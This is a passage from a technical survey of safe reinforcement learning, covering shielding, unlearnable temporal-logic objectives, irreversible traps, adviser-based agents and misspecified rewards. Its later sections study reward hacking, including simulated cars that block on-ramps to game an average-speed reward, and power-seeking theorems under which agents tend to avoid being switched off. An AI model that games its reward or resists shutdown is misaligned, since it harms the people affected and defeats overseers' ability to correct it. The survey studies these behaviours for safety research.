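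Transitions that never occurred in the data are harder to deal with. No finite number of trials can show that a transition is impossible, so without further knowledge every action might lead straight to "broken". On a route of 100 steps, each tested 1,000 times without incident, these possibilities add up to a worst-case risk of 0.31. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the designers know either the transition graph, which records which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, or a number p_min such that every possible transition has at least that probability. If the lower bounds for the next states seen so far add up to more than 1 − p_min, any other next state would have a probability below p_min, so there can't be one. With p_min = 0.01, about 370 trials that all end in the same state are enough to rule out any others.

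Another theorem bounds the reward lost in the real MDP. This loss goes to zero as the estimates improve, provided that the computed β also becomes exact. The bound is loose because it multiplies the estimation error by the expected time until a run is either lost or permanently safe. With an error of 0.001, an expected time of 100 steps and a policy whose worst-case risk is 0.05 below the threshold, the bound is two thirds of the largest possible loss.

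The team tested the shield on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, using 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shields met the safety threshold wherever the team could build them. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples made the intervals too wide for any robust shield to exist. A shield built from the observed frequencies alone often earned more reward but frequently missed the threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. With more data, the robust shields came close to the reward of a shield built from the true probabilities. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above about 0.18. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that ignoring uncertainty is harmful than that the guarantee holds, which depends on the proof.

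### Learning from a fixed dataset

Robust shielding needs a simulator, or existing data, that covers every relevant action in every state. Galesloot and colleagues consider designers who have only a fixed dataset recorded under an older policy. The designers must also know the transition graph and which states are unsafe or targets. Galesloot and colleagues use the dataset and this knowledge to build an interval MDP, and permit an action if the worst-case probability of then reaching a target safely exceeds 1 − θ. With the chosen confidence, every permitted action actually leaves a way to keep the risk at or below θ.

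Even with perfect data, this guarantee allows individually acceptable risks to add up to more than θ, because the offline shield, like the δ-shield, assumes the safest behaviour after each action and ignores risks already taken. Galesloot and colleagues ignore past risk to keep the computation tractable. The theorem also assumes that every state has a permitted action. Where none exists, their implementation falls back on the actions closest to the threshold, and the guarantee no longer applies.

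They used the shield to restrict two algorithms that try to improve on the older policy, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, the average result of the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded agents with little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The guarantee probably had little to do with the Pac-Man result, because the maze had a threshold of 0.01, and in a model with a million transitions a Hoeffding margin of 0.01 at 90 per cent confidence requires about 84,000 trials of every action.

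### Learning while acting

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start without data. The designers know the unsafe states and the transition graph, and the agent can only act from the initial state onwards. The program re-estimates the intervals and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes by default.

A cautious shield can prevent the agent from gathering the data that would relax it. Suppose the interval for an action's risk runs from 0.10 to 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20. A robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, even if its true risk is 0.10, and the interval may then never shrink. An optimistic shield uses the lower end and permits the action. Brorholt and colleagues mostly use robust shields but let the agent pick a random action in 5 per cent of steps, including actions that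 the shield would block. Safety is therefore not guaranteed while the agent gathers data. The default method for updating the intervals also lacks a finite-data guarantee, though it converges to the true probabilities if the agent keeps trying every action indefinitely.

In a simulated orbit around a gravity well, the unshielded agent's final policy ended in an unsafe state in 99.2 per cent of episodes, against about 4 per cent with the adaptive shield. In an aircraft task, the rate with the shield was still 8.3 per cent, above the 5 per cent threshold. The agent had settled early on an imperfect route, and the shield kept it there because less familiar states had wider intervals and so their estimated risk was higher.

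*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead trains two policies at once, a task policy to gain reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of breaking the safety rule. At step t, the shield allows a task action if taking it and then following the backup policy carries a risk below an allowance εₜ. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The method's exact mode needs the transition probabilities. Its model-based mode estimates them by counting, and its model-free mode learns the risk of each action directly. These two learning modes don't need the transition graph, but they do need a horizon H long enough for every unacceptable risk to show up within H steps.

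The conditions in their main theorem do not quite guarantee that the whole run has a risk of at most ν. The theorem requires the backup policy's initial risk to be below ν and the allowances to sum to at most ν. Suppose ν = 0.05 and the first two steps each have an allowance of 0.02. The robot starts at a gate that breaks it with probability 0.04 whatever it does, and then chooses between a harmless detour and a shortcut that breaks it with probability 0.019. The backup policy has a risk of 0.04, so the conditions hold. The backup policy acts at the gate, and the shield then permits the shortcut, so the total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.019 = 0.058, which exceeds ν. The guarantee is correct if the backup policy's initial risk plus all the allowances is at most ν.

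In the model-based mode, the guarantee also requires a number of visits to each state-action pair that grows with (H/ε′)² × S, where S is the number of states and ε′ is smaller than the step allowance. For 100 states, a horizon of 20, and ν = 0.05 spread evenly over 100 steps, this gives 160 billion visits to each pair, before constants and logarithms. In tests on small environments, the method nonetheless reached the required safety level in almost all cases. Those results cover only the last 100 episodes of training, not the early ones, when the agent had the least data.

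When the transition probabilities were known, Goodall and Belardinelli found that their method earned more reward than the budget method in all four environments they tried. In a grid world with bombs, for example, it earned 26.3 against 19.0. They attribute the difference to the budget method's much larger set of choices.

| Method | What the designers must know | Source of data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
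| Robust shielding | Safety rule; transition graph or p_min | Simulator or earlier data | Limits the risk of the whole run, with stated confidence |
| Offline shielding | Unsafe and target states; transition graph | Fixed dataset | Each permitted action leaves a safe enough continuation, with stated confidence |
| Adaptive shielding | Unsafe states; transition graph | The agent's own runs | None in the default version |
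| RECREG, model-based | Safety rule; horizon H | The agent's own runs | Limits the risk of the run after enough visits, with the corrected condition |

### Properties that no amount of data settles

Learning theory sets a limit on all such methods. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, study agents that try to maximise the probability of satisfying a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). A formula is PAC-learnable if some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability in every MDP, after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the MDP, the tolerated error and the confidence. They prove that a formula is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. For example, "the robot does not break within 100 steps" is PAC-learnable, but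 "the robot never breaks" is not, because the robot may still break after any number of steps without breaking.

The proof uses two worlds that look alike. A robot is in a room with two buttons, A and B, and has to press one at every step. In the first world, A opens the exit with probability p and B breaks the robot with probability p. In the second world, the buttons are swapped. Otherwise a press does nothing. The robot is safe forever once it leaves, so the best policy in either world is to always press the button that can open the exit, and a robot that follows it never breaks.

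1. With probability (1 − p)ᴺ, nothing happens in N test presses. The data are then the same in both worlds.
2. Whatever policy the robot adopts, something eventually happens. If A was the button pressed, the robot is safe in the first world and would have been broken in the second. If it was B, the reverse holds. The policy's probabilities of staying safe in the two worlds therefore add up to 1.
3. The best policy in each world stays safe with probability 1, so no policy can come within less than 0.5 of the best in both. After quiet data, the learner is wrong with probability at least one half in at least one world.
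4. The total probability of error is therefore at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping it below δ requires N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this means 230 presses if p = 0.01 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The learner does not know p, so no number of presses fixed in advance is enough. The same argument applies to the liveness property "the robot eventually leaves". Yang and colleagues extend it to every formula for which no fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it.

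The soundness theorem for robust shields still holds despite this result because it requires only safety, whereas PAC-learnability requires a policy close to the best one. After quiet data, the adversary can make either button fatal, so the worst-case risk is 1 and no shield exists, and the designers learn that they lack data. If the room also had a lever known to do nothing, the shield would let the robot pull it forever, which is safe. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, had already proved that their algorithm finds the best policy for an LTL formula in a finite MDP, but only in the limit of endless learning, which the impossibility result does not rule out.

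### Ways around the limit

A deadline removes the problem. If the robot only has to survive 100 steps and an error of 0.01 is tolerable, either button is good enough when p is below 0.0001. When p is larger, about 23,000 test presses are very likely to show which button is which. But the deadline has to be long enough. Brorholt and colleagues tested a crossroads where one road is safe and the other earns more but carries a risk that builds up over 100 steps. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1 per cent of episodes when the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, and always safe when it looked 100 or more steps ahead.

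Knowing the smallest transition probability also works, because the formula for N then gives a fixed number. With p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the two-button room needs about 2,300 presses. Such a minimum may be easy to state for a game or a machine with a known mechanism, but for a robot among people, assuming one is close to assuming that nothing very rare ever happens.

Knowing the transition graph settles the original example without any data, since only one button can break the robot, but it does not remove the limit in general. Suppose either button can open the exit or break the robot. In the first world, when pressing a button has an effect, A opens the exit nine times out of ten and B one time out of ten, and in the second world these rates are swapped. The two worlds then have the same graph, the two success probabilities still add up to 1, and the same lower bound on N applies for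 errors below 0.4.

Another reply is to discount the future. If p is one in a million and the discount factor is 0.99, even the wrong button has a discounted probability of only about 0.0001 of breaking the robot. Yang and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that some such relaxed versions of LTL are PAC-learnable. Discounting also changes the requirement, as it does for cost budgets. Some of the relaxed versions have a setting that makes their optimal policy optimal for the original formula too, but finding that setting requires the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

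## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

A tester who estimates the risk of crossing the ledge from ten breaks in 1,000 crossings has to break ten robots, so this method works only if someone repairs or replaces the robot, or if the crossings take place in a simulator. An agent that learns in the real world, with nobody to reset it, may be destroyed in the trial that would have taught it what to avoid.

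### Why most guarantees assume that mistakes are reversible

Learning theory usually judges an agent by its regret, which is the best policy's expected reward over T steps minus the agent's. A learning algorithm succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per step shrinks to zero. Most proofs that an algorithm succeeds assume that the MDP is ergodic or communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under a suitable policy.

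The assumption limits how much reward the agent can lose through a mistake. Suppose that each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 and that the agent can always get back to where it wants to be in about 100 steps. A mistake then loses it at most about 100 in reward. Fifty mistakes lose it at most about 5,000, which is 0.5 per cent of the maximum reward over a million steps, so the agent can try everything and still lose little. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) explains that many exploration methods do roughly this by favouring states that the agent has rarely visited.

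The building site is not ergodic, because "broken" is an absorbing state. If the robot breaks at step 100, it loses the reward of the remaining 999,900 steps. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls such a state a trap, meaning that once the agent is inside, its regret must grow in proportion to T. Moldovan and Abbeel object that researchers treat ergodicity as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems.

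Resetting the agent after every episode also removes the problem, since a fatal mistake then affects only one episode. Comparing the agent with the best any policy could do from its current state removes it too, because a broken robot then counts as performing perfectly if no policy could do better.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that meet this last standard, meaning that in every computable environment their value converges to the best value available from where they are. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, since any neglected course of action might turn out better. For any event, such as the agent's destruction, they prove that with probability 1 it either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. The proof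 assumes that no course of action earns near-maximal reward forever. They call an agent that can no longer reach its own destruction incapacitated, though this need not be bad, since a railing along a ledge would have the same effect. The theorem need not apply to an agent that aims to do well in fewer environments.

### The two levers

A robot is in a room with two identical levers and has to pull one. In one possible world, the left lever gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the right lever destroys the robot, which then receives no reward. In the other, the levers are swapped.

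1. Before the first pull, the robot observes the same things in both worlds. It therefore pulls the left lever with the same probability p in both.
2. Its probability of destruction is 1 − p in the first world and p in the second.
3. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.
4. Destruction costs the robot T over T steps. In at least one world, its expected regret is therefore T/2 or more.

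Kosoy gives a version of this argument, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call theirs the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The robot can do no better than toss a coin. In the room with two buttons that usually did nothing, it could collect data before anything irreversible happened, but here the first trial that gives it any information is irreversible. With ten such rooms in a series, there are 1,024 possible worlds, and in at least one of them the robot's probability of survival is below 0.1 per cent.

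The argument has four premises that one can change:

- The robot knows nothing that distinguishes the levers. Prior knowledge would change this, for example a transition graph that shows which lever can lead to destruction.
- Nothing it has experienced elsewhere tells it about these levers. This fails if similar states have similar risks and the robot has met a similar lever before.
- It has to pull one. A safe default, such as waiting, would remove the need.
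- Nobody can help. An adviser who knows the room could pull the right lever.

A safe default prevents disaster but doesn't guarantee low regret. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 per step by waiting, and a single lever leads to 1 per step forever in one world and 0 forever in the other. Waiting doesn't reveal which world the robot is in. Over T steps, its regrets in the two worlds add up to 0.5T regardless of when or whether it pulls the lever, so its regret is at least T/4 in one of them. The algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues also relies on a safe default, but it can keep its regret low because its runs restart and its budget allows an occasional accident.

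### Exploring only where the way back is open

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. For example, a novice with a model helicopter practises close to the ground, where switching it off still lands it safely, and a careful skier avoids a valley with no lift. The agent starts at a home state, explores, and receives a recall signal at a random time. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy then brings the agent home with probability at least δ. This probability averages over chance, the recall time and the agent's uncertainty about which MDP it is in.

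A single return policy must work for all the MDPs that the agent considers possible. Suppose a robot can drop into a basement with two doors, one leading home and the other into a pit, and does not know which is which. A way home exists in either case, but the robot would have to choose a door without knowing which one is safe. The definition therefore forbids the drop when δ is above 0.5.

The agent also should not average its uncertain models into one, because the average can overstate its chance of escaping a situation. Suppose a room has a door that always opens in one possible world and never opens in the other, and each world has probability 0.5. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get out eventually, when its true chance is 0.5.

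Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. They therefore compute a lower bound on the probability of return. The method uses the averaged transition probabilities but subtracts a penalty at each step for how far the true probabilities are expected to fall short of them. For the door, the penalty is 0.5 per attempt and the bound is 0, so the robot stays out of the room. Every policy whose bound is high enough is δ-safe, but the method also rejects some δ-safe policies. The method is almost as fast as planning in a known MDP, and it handled grid worlds of up to 50 × 100 cells. In tests that included Martian terrain, it explored better than methods that ignore safety.

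The random recall time weakens the guarantee just as discounting weakens a cost budget. For any δ below 1, a plan that is certain to destroy the robot is still δ-safe if it does so late enough, because the recall signal will very probably have come by then. The ability to return also depends on what the state records. If it includes a vase and the fuel level, a robot that breaks the vase can never return to its home state, but neither can one that burns fuel for a useful purpose.

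### Learning from similar states

To infer a danger before meeting it, an agent needs some way to relate situations it has seen to ones it hasn't. Suppose a robot's stability margin changes by at most 0.1 per degree of slope, and it measures a margin of 0.5 on a slope of 10 degrees. The margin is then positive on every slope below 15 degrees. The robot can try 14 degrees, measure a margin of 0.3, and conclude that slopes below 17 degrees are safe. It can continue like this without ever testing a slope that might tip it over, as long as someone tells it a first safe slope to start from.

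This reasoning fails at a cliff edge, where one more step can change the outcome completely. Plaut and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk does jump at 3 mm, an assumption of similarity holds only if the description of the state places the two spots far apart. Whoever chooses that description therefore needs prior knowledge of where the jumps are.

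### Delegating to an adviser

Kosoy points out that for any task people can do, the knowledge needed to avoid traps already exists. The difficulty is getting it into the agent, because much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as a formal model. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can instead let an adviser take any single action and observe what the adviser does.

The agent starts with N hypotheses, each of which pairs a possible MDP with a possible adviser, and one of them is true. All the MDPs have the same finite sets of states and actions and the same known reward function. The adviser must meet two conditions in every state:

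- It never takes an action that destroys long-run value.
- It takes a long-run optimal action with a probability above some ε.

The agent samples a hypothesis that fits its experience and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a period. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates to the adviser. In the room with two levers, the robot delegates once and sees the adviser pull the left lever. An adviser in the second world would never do that, so the robot rules out the second world and needs no further help.

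An agent with discount factor γ has a horizon h = 1/(1 − γ), the number of steps that matter to it. Kosoy proves that, leaving out constants, the agent loses at most h^(3/4) of reward compared with the best policy, and that the number of delegations grows like h^(1/4). A horizon of 10,000 steps would then mean 10 delegations and a loss of at most 10 per cent. But the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound on the loss is uninformative until the horizon reaches about 28 million steps. The designers also have to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon in advance.

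The adviser has to be safe but does not need to be skilled. In an environment without traps, even an adviser that acts at random satisfies both conditions, and the agent still learns to act almost optimally. The first condition is much harder to meet. Kosoy (2017) concedes that it is unrealistic for humans in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, which presents an earlier version of the theory. The condition also assumes an adviser who already avoids every catastrophe, which does not describe people who want an AI system's help in preventing one.

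Under that 2017 post, Michael Cohen, a co-author of the theorem about destroyed agents, objected that the result seemed to cover only ergodic MDPs. He pointed to a line in a proof that assumes, without loss of generality, that all states are reachable from the initial state, and wrote that discarding the unreachable states might leave only one. Kosoy has not replied on the post's Alignment Forum page, but the objection appears to be mistaken. The line requires that the agent can reach every state from the start, whereas ergodicity also requires that it can get back. In the room with two levers, the robot can reach its own destruction, so that state stays in the model. A single state remains only if the agent can never leave its starting point, and then there is nothing to learn. Cohen seems to have come to agree, since *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter,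 2020) describes the setting of Kosoy's 2019 paper as non-ergodic.

### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter drop the restriction to finite MDPs. Their agent considers a countable set of world-models, in which the next observation may depend on the whole history, and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. It then selects the most probable models until their total probability reaches β, such as 95 per cent, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

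An agent this cautious would hardly explore, so a mentor explores for it. At each step, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's value under these models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring tends to 0. They give no convergence rate for either result and note that traps make regret bounds impossible in environments this general. The agent can surpass its mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

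The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For an event E, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true world-model. The factor c compares the true model with a variant that is identical until E happens and pays nothing from then on. As long as E has not happened, both fit the data equally well, so experience can't rule out the variant. If β is high enough, the variant always remains among the models the agent considers. Causing E is then worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor. If the mentor never causes E, it probably never happens.

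Unlike with a shield, designers don't have to define E or even think of it. They do have to choose β, and a safe choice depends on c and w. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping the probability below 1 per cent requires β = 0.9999999. Events that take longer to describe tend to have a smaller c, so for any fixed β the bound is useless for sufficiently complicated disasters. Letting the mentor act for a long period at the start can raise w. The agent is also a theoretical ideal, since nobody can compute its beliefs except for very simple sets of models.

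### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues combine a mentor with similarity between states. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) introduced the approach but dealt only with avoiding catastrophe. Their newer work also bounds the loss of reward. There may be infinitely many states, each a point in n-dimensional space. The agent gets no resets, never observes its reward, and learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

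Under the similarity assumption, copying what the mentor does in a nearby state has nearly the right effect. More exactly, if the agent in state s takes the action the mentor would take in state s′, the next-state probabilities differ from those under the mentor's own action in s by at most L times the distance between s and s′. The mentor must also follow a fixed policy from a known class that is not too complex.

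At each step the agent predicts the mentor's action. It then looks for a state within distance T^(−1/(n+1)) in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If it finds one, it takes the predicted action, and otherwise it asks for help. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions.

The proof multiplies the number of wrong predictions by the harm each can do. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent acts on about T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong predictions. Each is made near a state where the mentor took the same action, so it changes the next state's probabilities by at most about T^(−2/(2n+2)). The total harm is therefore at most about T^(−1/(2n+2)), which goes to zero as the horizon grows. Even if every such harm loses the reward of all T steps, the regret is at most about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the number of requests has the same bound. Both grow more slowly than T. The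 regret compares separate runs from the same initial state, so it would include the reward lost on every step the agent spent in a trap the mentor avoided.

The bound on the share of steps in which the agent asks for help falls slowly unless n is small. Halving it requires a horizon 16 times as long when n = 1 and about 4 million times as long when n = 10. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier bound for infinite MDPs where every error is recoverable has the same exponent, which suggests that the slow rate comes from the number of dimensions rather than the traps. They say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, and building one remains a major open problem.

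### What the adviser has to supply

| | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | One of N known finite MDPs | Any from a countable set | MDP with infinitely many states and a similarity assumption |
| What the adviser must do | Avoid every trap; sometimes act optimally | Avoid the disaster in question | Follow a fixed policy from a known class |
| Requests for help | About h^(1/4) over a horizon of h | Probability tends to 0, no rate given | At most about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in T steps |
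| The agent nearly matches | The best policy | At least the mentor, eventually | The mentor |

In all three designs the adviser chooses the action instead of approving or vetoing the agent's choice. A good reason for this, as Cohen and Hutter point out, is that a person may fail to recognise that an unfamiliar series of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never have taken those actions. The adviser also has to act within a single step, which is easier for a doctor planning an operation than for a backup driver at high speed.

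The weakest requirement in the table, a fixed policy from a known class, gives the weakest guarantee. In Plaut and colleagues' setting, if the mentor enters a trap, the agent may follow and still have no regret. But their bound holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, because the agent never uses one, so it also covers harms that nobody thought to include in the reward. Kosoy's agent can do far better than its adviser, but it uses the reward function both to choose its actions and to define what counts as a trap. If breaking a window does not reduce the reward, a broken window is not a trap, and an adviser who breaks one still counts as safe.

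## Safety when the reward function is wrong

A reward function may leave out a harm, such as broken windows, because the designers didn't think of it, couldn't measure it or misjudged how much it matters. The agent then maximises a proxy reward, which differs from the true reward its designers intended. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is for a short total commute time, and the proxy reward is for a high average speed, which normally goes with short commutes. The self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which raised the average speed by letting highway traffic move faster but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

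Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns high reward by exploiting errors in its reward function. A wrong reward function matters most for harms that nobody specified, because designers can shield the agent against those they can specify. A safety proof that covers unspecified harms has to hold for a true reward that is at least partly unknown.

### Why almost any proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total reward under one and lowers it under the other. A reward function is trivial if every policy has the same expected total under it, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. A pair is not hackable if either function is trivial or the two are equivalent. Skalse and colleagues prove that every other pair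 is hackable in any finite MDP where the agent may follow any stochastic policy.

The robot on the building site shows how little disagreement this takes. Suppose its designers should have subtracted 10 for breaking but forgot to.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | 6 | 6 |
| Ledge, slow | 8 | 7.9 |
| Ledge, fast | 10 | 9 |
| Ledge, fast with probability 0.6, otherwise long way | 8.4 | 7.8 |

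The proxy and true rewards rank the three deterministic policies in the same order. But switching from always crossing slowly to the mixture in the last row raises the proxy reward by 0.4 and lowers the true reward by 0.1.

The proof uses occupancy measures, the discounted visit counts from the linear program for cost budgets:

1. A policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure.
2. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid region. From any policy that takes every action with positive probability, a small step in any direction within the region leads to the occupancy measure of another policy. For the robot, the region is a triangle whose corners are the three policies without randomness.
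3. Let g₁ and g₂ be arrows of length 1 that point in the directions in which the two rewards rise fastest within the region. If g₁ = g₂, the rewards are equivalent.
4. If they differ, take a small step in the direction g₁ − g₂. The first reward changes in proportion to 1 − g₁·g₂, which is positive, and the second in proportion to g₁·g₂ − 1, which is negative.

The argument applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and all policies sufficiently close to it. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, therefore doesn't help, because both sets meet this condition.

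Optimising an incorrect reward function can be safer when the agent chooses from a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that decides for each of three rooms whether to clean it. If the true reward is 1 for each clean room and the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no switch between the eight possible plans raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning just the other two rooms, although the second plan has twice the true reward. Omitting rooms from the proxy is harmless here as long as their total value is no more than that of any single room the proxy includes.

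Skalse and colleagues also claimed that any finite set containing two policies with different visit counts allows an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a non-trivial proxy must rank them either in the same order as a non-trivial true reward or in the opposite order. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with an imperfect world model, but finds no matching guarantee for finite sets of policies.

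The definition of hackability is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts every conflict between the proxy and the true reward, including those involving policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which an agent is unlikely to find by maximising the proxy. It also ignores the size of the loss. In the table, the policy with the highest proxy reward also has the highest true reward, so a robot that finds the optimum does no harm. The theorem rules out a proxy that is safe to improve in every way, but it doesn't show that a particular proxy will fail. A useful guarantee has to restrict which policies the agent may adopt or how hard it optimises.

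### The power-seeking theorems

Different wrong rewards may still lead to similar behaviour. Money is useful for many purposes, and a robot that is switched off can pursue none. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of it into theorems about MDPs. They define the power of a state as the value an optimal agent could get from it, averaged over many possible rewards:

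POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, whose rewards depend only on the state, and V*_R(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An absorbing "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent is instead in a room with two spots, A and B, and can stay at either or move between them, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

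Turner and colleagues use a symmetry argument to show that agents tend to go to high-power states, since high power doesn't by itself imply this. Suppose a robot must choose once between switching itself off and entering the room, and cares only about its long-run average reward. Assign the rewards 3, 1 and 0 in any order to "off" and the two spots in the room, A and B. The 3 goes to "off" in two of the six possible assignments and to a spot in the room in the other four, so the robot enters the room in those four.

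The general proof pairs each reward function that makes "off" strictly best with the one obtained by swapping the rewards of "off" and A. The new function makes A best, and different functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour entering the room as favour switching off. This is the sense of "most" in the theorems, which hold for any starting reward function.

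For discounted rewards, the argument needs three conditions:

- The MDP is finite, the agent observes its state, and its policy is optimal.
- The options after one action contain an exact copy of the options after the other. Swapping pairs of states must turn every pattern of visits available after the second action into one available after the first.
- The agent can't reach the states behind either action by some other route.

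Exact copies are rare in realistic models. The condition is easier to meet for agents that maximise average reward, because only the states they can stay in permanently have to match. Shutdown is usually modelled as a single absorbing state, so these agents avoid it under most reward functions if there are other states they can stay in.

The building site example doesn't meet the condition for a tendency either way, because "arrived" and "broken" are each a single absorbing state. Swapping their rewards turns every reward function that favours arriving into one that favours breaking. If "arrived" instead led to nine rooms where the robot could settle, "broken" would have the highest reward in only one in ten rearrangements of the rewards, so the tendency to survive comes from what the robot can do after it arrives.

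### From most rewards to actual agents

Trained agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure takes some input, such as a reward function, and produces an outcome. It is retargetable if rearranging the input can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that every input leading to set A has n rearrangements that lead to set B, and that no two inputs share any of these. Then, by counting, at least n times as many rearrangements lead to B as to A.

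Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a simplified Pac-Man who can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. For each assignment of utilities that makes death best, swapping death's utility with that of either fruit gives two assignments that make survival best. A training method doesn't have to find the optimum for this pattern to hold, but changing the reward must be able to redirect it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with many rooms, the learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, so no change of reward can redirect it to the others. An algorithm that explores better can be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli infer that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, but they present the extension to real-world agents as speculation.

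The wider theorem also covers a procedure that ignores its input and picks one of the three outcomes at random. A Pac-Man that chooses this way survives two times out of three without pursuing anything. The result therefore mainly concerns the number of outcomes on each side, and the term "seeking" power describes it only loosely.

A bigger problem is that a result about most rearrangements of a reward function may not hold for most agents. The theorems count every rearrangement equally, but designers don't choose rewards by shuffling numbers. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines meeting an old lady. He values helping her across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements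 that favour crime, but hardly changes the probability that he commits a crime.

This objection is correct about what the theorem proves. Basing a prediction on the share of rearrangements also requires a claim about which rewards or goals training tends to produce. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking. Thorstad thinks capable systems learn enough about human values to make gross errors unlikely. When he gave the language model GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about an agent trained for a long time on a proxy reward, because such an agent may understand what its designers intended and still have learned to maximise the proxy.

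The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and which it never leaves. If Dreamland has three states and the room has two spots, Dreamland contains the best final state in three rearrangements out of five. Either most agents would enter Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to remove, or they would treat all its states alike, in which case we learn little from counting states. The second answer seems right. A defender can still say that real reward functions distinguish many outcomes of staying active and few of being switched off, but the theorem doesn't show this.

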